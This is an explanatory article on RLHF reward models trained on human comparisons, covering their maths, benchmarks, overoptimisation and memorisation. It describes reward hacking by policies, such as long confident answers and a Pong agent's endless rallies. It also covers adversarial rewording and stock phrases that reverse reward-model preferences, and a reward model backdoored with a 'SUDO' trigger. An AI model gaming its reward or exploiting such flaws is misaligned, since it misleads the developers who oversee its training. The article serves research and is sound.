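# Fixed reward models trained on human comparisons: strengths, overfitting, cost and alternatives

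## What is a reward model trained on human comparisons?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a score meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. It usually learns from comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training adjusts the network until its scores agree with thousands of such choices. Developers then use the scores to train a second model, the policy, which writes the responses. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

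The method exists because many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to define success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, but a person watching can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Having a person grade every attempt would cost too much, because reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, can need hundreds or thousands of hours of attempts. A reward model learns from a limited set of human choices and can then score any number of new attempts in the person's place, for only the cost of computing.

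### Origins

Christiano and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots, not language. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the one that looked closer to the goal. 900 such choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to train one simulated robot to do backflips. Others had trained agents on human judgements before. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cites TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions directly.

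Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, training it to continue text in a given style and to summarise articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used larger models to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to a general assistant, InstructGPT, which was trained on all sorts of requests that customers had sent to OpenAI. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Lambert describes RLHF as now one of several training stages, alongside newer ones that reward answers a program can check.

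### The pipeline, step by step

The process starts with a language model that already follows instructions reasonably well. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations, good responses that contractors wrote by hand.

To collect comparisons, developers then sample two responses to each prompt, usually from the model they intend to improve. They can also use other sources, as Stiennon and colleagues did when they included summaries from baseline systems and summaries written by the Reddit posters themselves. A labeller reads both responses and picks one. Labellers choose between responses instead of scoring each out of ten because people are more consistent that way. Christiano and colleagues and Ziegler and colleagues both tried asking for absolute scores and found that people struggled to give consistent ones.

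Much of a labeller's time goes into reading the prompt, so it is more efficient to collect more than one comparison per prompt. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four responses and asked for the best. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36 comparisons.

In the third step, developers train the scoring model. It typically starts as a copy of a language model, which already represents what the text means. Developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number. They then train the whole network on the comparisons, using the formula below.

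In the final step, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. All the OpenAI language papers above used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. The score covers the whole response, so it doesn't directly indicate which sentences raised or lowered it. No person takes part in this step, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels.

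### From choices to scores

Turning a pile of choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

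Christiano and colleagues compare the reward model's scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If two options have equal scores, the model predicts that people will choose each half the time. Each extra point of difference between the scores multiplies the odds that people prefer the higher-scoring option by e, about 2.7.

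Training then looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log P(preferred over rejected)

with natural logarithms here and throughout.

Suppose the model scores response A at 2 and response B at 1. If the person chose A, the margin (the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's) is 1. The formula gives that choice a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%, so the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the person chose B, the probability is 27% and the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69 on every pair, which is lower than the loss for confidently predicting the wrong choice. The correction is also stronger when the model gave the person's choice a lower probability. The push to widen the gap in A's favour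 is proportional to 0.27 if the person chose A, and the push the other way is proportional to 0.73 if the person chose B.

The loss never reaches zero. Even when the model already orders a pair correctly, widening the margin between the two scores lowers the loss slightly, so enough passes over the same data push the scores towards extremes that the evidence does not support. For this reason developers commonly go through the comparisons only once, as Lambert notes. As a different safeguard, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even on easy cases. Under that assumption the 73% in the example becomes 71%, and the model cannot predict a choice with more than 95% confidence, however large the margin.

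The Bradley–Terry model only approximates how people choose. It gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent a labeller who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When labellers want different things, it fits one set of scores to all of them.

### Why only differences within a prompt matter

If the same two responses scored 102 and 101, the margin would still be 1, the predicted preference 73% and the loss 0.31. Adding a constant to both scores multiplies the numerator and denominator of the Bradley–Terry fraction by the same factor, which cancels. The absolute level of a score therefore has no meaning on its own, and developers set it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their demonstrations.

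Scores for responses to different prompts are not necessarily comparable. Both responses in a training comparison answer the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for that prompt does not change the loss, and the constant can differ between prompts. A limerick with a score of 3 and a tax explanation with a score of 1 may therefore be equally good. Shifting every score by the same amount does not fix this. The main uses of the scores avoid the problem because they compare responses to the same prompt. However, Lambert describes a variant of rejection sampling (fine-tuning a model on its own best-scoring responses) that keeps the top scores across all prompts together, which relies on comparisons between prompts that the training data does not contain.

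The size of the differences does carry meaning. Doubling the scores to 4 and 2 would raise the predicted preference from 73% to 88%.

### Two ways to use the scores

Reinforcement learning on the raw score alone tends to go wrong, because the policy can wander into kinds of text that the reward model never saw. So developers subtract a penalty. Writing π for the policy in training and π₀ for the model it started from, the reward for response y to prompt x is

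R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)]

The logarithm is positive when the trained policy is more likely than the starting model to produce the response. Its average over the trained policy's responses is the KL divergence, the field's standard measure of how far a policy has moved. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two models behave identically. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, since their labellers judged only style.

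The coefficient β sets the exchange rate between score and movement. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, state the known solution of this trade-off: the ideal policy takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With scores of 2 and 1 and β = 1, the better response gains on the other by a factor of 2.7. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. (A constant added to every score for one prompt disappears in the rescaling, which is why the arbitrary levels do no harm to this ideal solution.)

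The other method, best-of-n, involves no training of the policy at all. The model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest scorer. The model's weights stay as they were, but the responses that come out follow a new distribution, and one can ask how far it lies from the old one. The usual answer is

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

Each response has a rank u, the fraction of all possible responses that score below it. For a single random sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n·u^(n−1), so values near 1 are more likely. The average logarithm of that density over the selected responses is log n − (n−1)/n.

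The KL divergence grows slowly with the number of samples. It is 0.64 nats for best-of-4 and 1.8 for best-of-16. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), 1,000 samples per prompt corresponded to about 6 nats and 60,000 to about 10.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which papers had treated as exact for years, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a question with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. With any number of samples, selection can at most return the better answer every time, and that distribution is log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps rising with n. It is accurate when the n samples are very unlikely to contain the same response twice, which is a fair assumption for paragraphs of text but not for yes-or-no answers.

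KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in score.

### What "fixed" means, and three ways to fail

A fixed, or static, reward model keeps the same weights while the policy trains against it. The policy changes with every update, but its responses are still scored by a reward model trained on comparisons between older responses.

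In the original method, Christiano and colleagues kept updating the reward model while the agent trained. The agent kept acting, people kept comparing its latest clips, and the reward model was repeatedly refitted to all the choices so far. Ziegler and colleagues tried both arrangements and said that collecting all the labels beforehand made training much simpler, which is the main appeal of freezing the reward model. An intermediate option, noted by Ouyang and colleagues, is to repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons from the newest policy, though most of their own data came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

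Critics of fixed reward models often run together three failures that have different causes.

A reward model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training comparisons that do not hold for new ones. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass because the same response appeared in up to eight pairs. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together prevented this. This overfitting can occur before any policy is trained on the reward model, and testing the reward model on comparisons held out from training reveals it.

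Overoptimisation means pushing the score so far that real quality levels off or falls. Researchers call the score being optimised the proxy reward, and call the standard that represents what people want the gold reward. In a typical case, a policy learns to write long, confident answers that keep gaining proxy reward without being more helpful. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training data but badly on new data for the same task. An overoptimised policy does improve at the task it was trained on, but that task differs from what people want.

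Staleness is a loss of accuracy caused by changes in the world since the data was collected. Christiano and colleagues produced it deliberately by collecting comparisons only at the start of training. In the video game Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Staleness can also arise without a change in the policy, if users tire of a writing style that earlier labellers liked.

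In practice, the failures make each other worse. The Pong agent's reward model was out of date, and optimisation then pushed the agent towards behaviour that the reward model misjudged. One failure can also occur without the other. In best-of-n sampling, every candidate is an ordinary sample from an unchanged model, so the policy has not drifted, but Gao and colleagues still saw the gold reward fall once n was large enough.

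## What do human comparisons capture well?

People can often tell which of two responses is better even when they could not write either one or state the rule they are applying. For example, Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. No person could demonstrate the movement, because the robot is a single jointed leg, but the project's contractors took only three to five seconds on average to compare two clips. Similarly, someone who could not explain a mortgage clearly can usually tell which of two explanations is clearer.

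A reward model can train an agent from a small number of human comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, an agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model scored the rest.

### The founding experiments

To test whether learned scores capture a goal, Christiano and colleagues first used tasks with a known true reward and hid that reward from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, but with 5,500 human comparisons the agents improved on most of them and matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some.

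In Enduro, human labels worked better than the game's score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, but the labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human labels, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Each result from human labels came from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

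Summaries have no true score to check against, so Stiennon and colleagues measured how often labellers preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the one the poster had written. They collected 64,832 comparisons. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons won 61% of the time, while a much larger model trained only to imitate human summaries won 43%. Some of the gain came from writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the comparison-trained models' win rates by about 5 percentage points, though the 6.7-billion-parameter version still won about 65% of the time.

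The summarization reward models were sensitive to meaning. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the larger model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model preferred the original 97.2% of the time. The reward models also predicted labellers' preferences better than ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that counts words shared with a reference summary. On summaries from policies trained with human feedback, the reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time, while ROUGE agreed about half the time, no better than chance.

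In the best-known result, Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. This exaggerates what the comparisons contributed, because InstructGPT was also fine-tuned on hand-written demonstrations and GPT-3 was not. In a fairer test, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT 73% of the time over a model of the same size that was fine-tuned only on the demonstrations.

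The prompts help explain why comparisons were so useful. About 57% of them asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification or question-answering tasks, which a program can grade easily. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks that a program can mostly grade. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time, respectively.

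### How closely scores match choices

The simplest measure of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons set aside before training, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the response that the person chose. Random guessing would score 50%. No model can reach 100%, because people disagree with each other. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the reward model predicted their choices with 72.4% accuracy. Its accuracy was 69.6% for labellers whose choices were not used in training.

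The reward model predicted a labeller's choice 72% of the time, about as well as another labeller would have (72.6%), but it may still have fallen short of the best possible accuracy. Suppose that on every pair the same fraction q of labellers favours the more popular response. Two labellers picked at random then agree with probability q² + (1−q)², so an agreement rate of 72.6% implies that q is about 0.84. A model that always gave the popular response the higher score would be right 84% of the time. But if labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the same agreement rate implies a maximum accuracy of 72.6%. The true maximum lies somewhere between these two figures, so 72% could be close to it or well below it.

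Agreement also depends on the task and on how carefully researchers train the labellers. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers regular feedback, and the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset from Anthropic, is noisier; *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 63% for it. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on the same dataset. Using the text alone, none reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Given additional measurements such as each response's length and toxicity, the best model reached 0.84.

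A second kind of test uses votes from ordinary users, who, unlike hired labellers, don't follow written instructions. On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called PPE that includes 16,038 of these votes from 6,120 people. The best reward model tested in that paper matched 66.6% of the votes. In Wang and colleagues' more recent comparison of about 20 models, most scored between 59% and 65% on the same test. The best, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, reached 70.6%, though the comparison leaves out that family's strongest models.

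*DualEval* (2026) reports higher figures for a proprietary reward model, from 72% on miscellaneous prompts to 88% on mathematics, compared with 57% to 71% for a public one. The samples were small, with 120 to 376 votes per subject. Both models did best on mathematics, presumably because voters usually reject a wrong answer there.

A third kind of test relies little on votes. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) give the reward model one good response and three bad ones for each of 1,865 prompts, so guessing scores 25%. They considered preferences too subjective a target, so they decided which response was good mainly through automatic checks, AI judges and manual inspection. In their results, the best model scored 84.1 out of 100 overall. It scored 98 at spotting answers that stray from the question and 97 on safety, but 66 on precise instructions such as "Answer without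 the letter u". For RM-Bench, another test of correctness, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists scores of roughly 65 to 72 for older reward models and 96 for the best recent one.

A score of 84 on RewardBench 2 and a score of 70 on user votes therefore measure different abilities. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model can recognise errors, while user votes test whether it can predict what one user liked. The highest achievable score on user votes is lower because another user might have voted the other way.

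### Does higher accuracy produce a better policy?

Frick and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used each of nine reward models to pick better and worse responses to the same 8,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each reward model's choices, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without reinforcement learning against a score. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes.

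The reward models that best predicted earlier votes tended to produce the policies that users liked best, with a correlation of 0.77. This is encouraging but imprecise, because with only nine models the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers had also compared many possible predictors before singling out accuracy. The gains were modest. The best policy scored 38 rating points above the original model, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55% of votes between them. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original.

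Malik and colleagues found that how well a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts its usefulness depends on how developers use the model. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and similar skills. The models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with their results. Most of these tests, like the benchmark, have right answers, so the correlation is better evidence about correctness than about taste. The benchmark was a much poorer guide for reinforcement learning with PPO. Among the 17 reward models they tried, decent ones with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some high scorers barely improved the policy, most often when the reward model and the policy had started from different language models.

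*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example with generative reward models, which write out a judgement before choosing a response. Two of these models had almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks: 74.1% and 74.7% on one, 87.9% and 88.5% on another, and 65.2% and 65.1% on the user votes. A policy trained with rewards from the first model kept improving, but the measured quality of an identical policy trained with the second collapsed even as its rewards rose steadily.

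Lai and colleagues trace the difference to the reasons behind the choices. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the other is clinical. A reward model that picks the first because of its bullet points is scored as correct, but a policy trained on its choices learns to write bullet points. Across their reward models, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policy. When they counted a choice as correct only if an AI judge also approved of the reasoning, the correlation rose above 0.92. The low correlations are partly due to how similar the models were. Their accuracies on one benchmark all fell between 73% and 76%, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. But *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports that RMB, a benchmark covering 49 real-world scenarios, also found only a weak link between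 accuracy on pairs and later results.

Poor accuracy is therefore a good reason to reject a reward model. But among decent models, a few extra points of accuracy are only weak evidence of which one will train the better policy.

### What one score leaves out

Ouyang and colleagues say that their RLHF procedure aligns a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves. This is more careful than saying that RLHF aligns a model with human preferences, as developers often do. Even within such a group, one score per response leaves out much of the information about people's preferences.

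Much of the disagreement between people who compare responses probably reflects real differences in what they find helpful, rather than carelessness. Wang and colleagues looked at two datasets in which several people judged the same material. In MultiPref, at least one person preferred each response in 46% of the pairs. In HelpSteer2, people rated single responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and 24% of the responses received both low and high ratings. Careless labelling would have affected every question, but people agreed completely about harmlessness on 87% of the MultiPref examples.

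Suppose that 60% of the people who ask a certain question want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one, and that labellers divide in the same way. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the short answer scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than the detailed one. The gap would be the same if the 40% found short answers useless, or if every labeller found the two answers nearly equal and chose the short one 60% of the time. The gap depends only on how often labellers choose each answer, so it doesn't measure how strongly they prefer it.

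Training can then magnify the majority's lead. If it reaches the ideal trade-off between score and KL divergence, it multiplies the ratio of short answers to detailed ones by e^(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β), which is about 58 when β = 0.1. A model that began by writing each kind of answer half the time would then write the short one 98% of the time, although two in five people preferred the detailed one.

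Labellers also lack the user's context. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to infer what a customer wanted from the prompt alone, and acknowledged that the labellers might be wrong. A request to summarise a lease could come from a tenant or a lawyer, and the better summary is different for each.

Finally, each label mixes several qualities. Oprea and Bâra point out that a labeller may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, but the model learns only which response won. The trade-off between these qualities then depends on the labelling instructions. For InstructGPT's training data, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation, they asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers cared most about those, so the reward model had learned a different trade-off from the one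 used to judge the result.

### Preferred, true and good for the user

Human preferences track truth fairly well where people can check the facts. On tasks such as summarising, where a response should only use information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A labeller can catch that kind of error by checking the response against the prompt. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Some of both improvements may come from the human-written demonstrations InstructGPT was also trained on.

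A model's appeal to users can also rise while its accuracy in mathematics falls. One of Lai and colleagues' policies improved from 26.5 to 53.1 on Arena-Hard, an automatic estimate of how much users would like a model's answers to difficult prompts, but fell from 67.6 to 58.3 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. A policy trained on their best reward model largely avoided this trade-off, scoring 60.2 on Arena-Hard and 67.2 on AIME.

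A response can also please its reader and leave them worse off. Labellers choose when they read the response, so they never learn whether, for example, encouraging feedback on a business plan led to a bad investment. Stiennon and colleagues warned that people could use their method to make models more persuasive and manipulate users' beliefs, or to make users dependent on the models. A test built on votes cannot detect such harm, because it counts whatever the user chose as correct.

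### Richer reward models

Some of these losses can be partly remedied, most simply by choosing labellers differently. Stiennon and colleagues argue that where people disagree about how a model should behave, developers should hire labellers from the groups the technology affects. This changes whose preferences the score reflects, but the reward model still produces a single score.

Another remedy is to rate qualities separately. ArmoRM, one of the reward models in Wang and colleagues' comparison, learned from 569,000 examples with ratings on up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. Reinforcement learning still needs a single reward, so somebody has to decide how much each attribute counts, but developers can see this decision and change it without collecting new labels.

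Wang and colleagues try to preserve disagreement between raters. Their model draws 32 possible scores for each response, and these can form separate clusters when raters disagree. It produced such clusters for 63% of the responses that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those on which raters roughly agreed, so separate clusters are weak evidence of disagreement.

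The spread of scores is more useful as a warning that the model may be wrong. When the model skipped the 30% of helpfulness comparisons in RMB it was least certain about, its accuracy on the rest rose from 81% to 88%. Policies trained on it also did slightly better than policies trained on two ordinary reward models. For ordinary RLHF, though, the method averages the 32 scores back into a single number.

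Only a reward model that scores answers differently for different users or groups would solve the problem of the short and detailed answers. Such a model needs information about the user and enough comparisons from each group to learn what that group prefers. Researchers also lack good ways to tell whether such a model works. *UXBench Pro* argues that the usual benchmarks do not test whether a reward model captures differences between users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) does test this, and it also compared its ranking of reward models with the ranking of the policies trained with them using PPO. The rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other personalised benchmarks.

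## What does a reward model overfit to?

An overfitted reward model may have memorised the labels of individual comparisons. It may also have learned a shortcut, which is a feature, such as length, that often accompanies the preferred response but isn't why people prefer it. Testing on randomly held-out comparisons reveals memorised labels but not shortcuts, because longer responses tend to win there too. A shortcut usually shows up only when the prompts, the people comparing the responses or the models writing them change.

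Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured one such change in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons between responses from 17 language models. On new prompts answered by the same 17 models, one reward model's rankings had a correlation of 0.705 with the reference rankings, where 1 is a perfect match. When four other language models answered the new prompts, the correlation fell to 0.587. The reference rankings came from ArmoRM, not from people, so inconsistent labellers cannot explain the drop. Overfitting may not explain all of it either, because the four new models were all small, so their answers may have been closer in quality and harder to rank.

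### Why training inflates scores

The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the score margin grows but never reaches zero (it is 0.049 at a margin of 3 and 0.002 at a margin of 6). A model that orders every training pair correctly can therefore still lower its loss by doubling all its scores, even though this changes no rankings and adds no information about human preferences.

Wrongly ordered pairs limit this inflation. If the model scores the rejected response 3 points higher, doubling all the scores raises the loss on that pair from 3.05 to 6.00, which cancels the reduction in loss on about 64 correctly ordered pairs with a margin of 3. A model that had learned only people's general tastes would get far more than one pair in 65 wrong, because people disagree so often. Inflating all the scores therefore lowers the total loss only once the model has memorised most of the comparisons that go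 against those tastes, as it can after several passes over the same data. Training can also widen the margins on just the easiest pairs.

Hong and colleagues traced the inflated margins mainly to the network's internal representation of each response, a long list of numbers that the final layer multiplies by its weights to produce a score. Those weights barely grew during training, but the representations of preferred and rejected responses moved further apart. The researchers argue that this spread makes scores unreliable on unfamiliar text, and results with two altered losses support their argument. A loss that gave extra credit for extreme scores produced consistently less accurate reward models. Another, which gave no further credit once a pair reached a set margin, sometimes did better than the ordinary loss on responses from unfamiliar models.

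Training also learns more from pairs whose responses look different, as Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show. For each pair, the size of the correction to the final layer is

(1 − P) × D

where P is the probability that the model gave to the person's choice and D is the distance between the two internal representations. Suppose the model gives the person's choice a probability of 27% in each of two pairs. If the representations in one pair are ten times as far apart, that pair moves the final layer ten times as much, although the model is equally wrong about both.

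The distance between the two responses' representations is large when, for example, one refuses a harmful request and the other complies, and small when they are nearly identical programs but one contains a fatal error. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the reasoning pairs had the closest representations and produced the weakest corrections. So the model learns least from pairs in which a small difference decides which response is right.

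### Length and other shortcuts

If the longer response wins 70% of the comparisons in a dataset, a reward model that only counted words could reduce its loss from 0.69 to 0.61 by scoring the longer response 0.85 points higher every time. The loss can fall like this whether the model has learned to count words or to recognise good answers.

Length is the best-known shortcut. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other features that reward models can favour, including the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") and bold text.

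None of these is always a mistake, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user wanted. To test when a preference for length is a mistake, *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses school mathematics questions, where padding a correct answer doesn't make it more correct. It defines a reward model as having a length bias if wordiness alone can make the model prefer a wrong answer. The paper also cites evidence that existing corrections for length often go too far and lead to poor results later.

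Style is an especially easy shortcut when different language models write the two responses. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), length alone distinguished the better model's answers from the worse one's in pairs of Qwen and Gemma models. The answers from a pair of Olmo 2 models were much closer in length, but formatting such as bold text and hash marks still distinguished them. These experiments used DPO, which learns from the same kind of comparisons as a reward model and can pick up the same cues.

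### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied which comparisons a reward model memorises and why. They measured each comparison's counterfactual memorisation, which is the average probability that reward models give to the person's choice when they trained on the comparison, minus the average when they did not. If those averages are 95% and 40%, the counterfactual memorisation is 0.55. When the value is near zero, the models may have been right either way or wrong either way, so the researchers also analysed the two averages separately.

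The data came from two public datasets in which people chatted with language models and judged the responses. PRISM contains 57,900 comparisons from about 1,400 users in 38 countries. In the first turn, users saw up to four responses from a pool of 21 models and scored each from 1 to 100. In later turns, they judged two responses from the winning model. The other dataset, Community Alignment, supplied 137,000 comparisons from about 770 people in India and the United States who wrote in English. In each turn, they picked the best of four responses from Llama 3.3 70B.

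For each dataset, the researchers trained the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 25 overlapping subsets. Each comparison was in 20 of the subsets and held out of the other five. They held out all of a user's comparisons together, so that a model could not learn someone's tastes from one comparison and apply them to another. They then measured 84 features of every response, such as its length, its politeness and whether it did what the user asked. They trained a small network to predict counterfactual memorisation from these features and information about the users and models. It accounted for 39% of the variation in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment.

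The reward models memorised comparisons where people had strong preferences. In PRISM, the bigger the gap between a user's scores for two responses, the better the models fitted that comparison after training on it. The gap made little difference when the comparison was held out. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation. Widening the margin between the model's scores for a pair that the user found easy to judge lowers the loss but does little to improve accuracy on new pairs. They argue that it would be better for the model to memorise close or controversial cases that no general rule covers.

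For PRISM, this result may partly come from the training loss, which depended on the gap between the user's scores. The same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not depend on such a gap. However, users in that dataset gave no scores, so the researchers had to estimate the strength of preference from the minority of prompts that several people had answered.

Reward models also learned artefacts of how each dataset was made. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models learned to favour the style of the language models that users usually liked, and did badly on new comparisons in which one of these favoured models lost. This knowledge has some value, since the reward models' ranking of the 21 language models closely matched the users' ranking. But it doesn't help a reward model recognise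 a good response from a disliked model, or judge responses from a model that was not in the dataset.

In Community Alignment, where every response came from the same model, the reward models did much worse on held-out comparisons from users with no more than a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The researchers concluded that the reward models had memorised a trace of how the data was collected. That may be right, but education and recruitment wave overlap so heavily in this group that the data cannot rule out the simpler explanation that these users wanted different things.

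The reward models relied too heavily on length and compliance when they judged new comparisons. They did well when the user had preferred the longer, more complex response, but when the user had preferred a brief one, they tended to be right only if they had trained on that comparison. The most heavily memorised comparisons in PRISM were typically ones in which the user preferred a short response, sometimes a single word. The models also generalised well to new cases in which the user preferred compliance with a request, but they had to memorise those in which the user preferred a refusal.

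Sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, explained little of the reward models' behaviour overall. The models did worse on new comparisons when only the preferred response accepted the user's framing without question, whereas a general bias toward agreement would have made them do better.

The study probably overstates how much a carefully trained reward model memorises. The researchers trained for three passes through the data to study memorisation, although accuracy on held-out comparisons was highest after one. However, to save computing they trained only a small set of added weights, which tends to reduce memorisation. A smaller repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but reward models many times larger may behave differently. The individual estimates are also noisy, with only five held-out runs per comparison. Memorisation was associated with short preferred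 responses, but the study does not establish that shortness causes it.

### When small changes of wording reverse a preference

If a reward model relies on surface features, rewording text without changing its meaning should sometimes reverse the model's preference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows this in four reward models, including two from the strong Skywork-Reward-V2 family. One method finds the words that most affect each score and asks GPT-4o to replace them with synonyms, repeating this until the preference flips.

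A second method adds a stock phrase to each response. In one example, the reward model correctly preferred 2 August 1776 to 4 July as the date the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. It switched to the wrong answer when the correct one came with a warning that it might be harmful or misleading and the wrong one came with a sentence calling it helpful and safe.

These examples show that reversals are possible but not that they are common, because the researchers kept only the pairs they managed to reverse. The stock phrases are also a debatable test, since someone who didn't know the date might reasonably trust an answer less if it came with a warning. The synonyms are a fairer test of whether the model responds to meaning, but the method searches for weak points, so the results are poor evidence about ordinary rewording. They are more relevant to reinforcement learning, which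 also searches for whatever raises the score.

The fourth reward model was an extreme case. Ten percent of its training examples were poisoned, so it could reverse its preference when the meaningless word "SUDO" appeared in the prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss cannot exclude such a cue if the cue predicts the labels.

The same paper proposes a fix that trains a small add-on to adjust the reward model's scores without changing the model. On harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF, the add-on restored the correct order in 81% to 100% of the pairs that stock phrases had reversed, depending on the reward model. For pairs that synonyms had reversed, it restored only 21% to 65%.

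### Can better training prevent overfitting?

The easiest remedy is to stop training early. In Verhoeven and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on held-out comparisons was 65% after one pass through PRISM and 63% after three. For Community Alignment, it was 72% and 69%. Stopping early limits the memorisation of individual labels, but it is unlikely to remove shortcuts, because a cue that appears in thousands of comparisons is repeated many times in a single pass.

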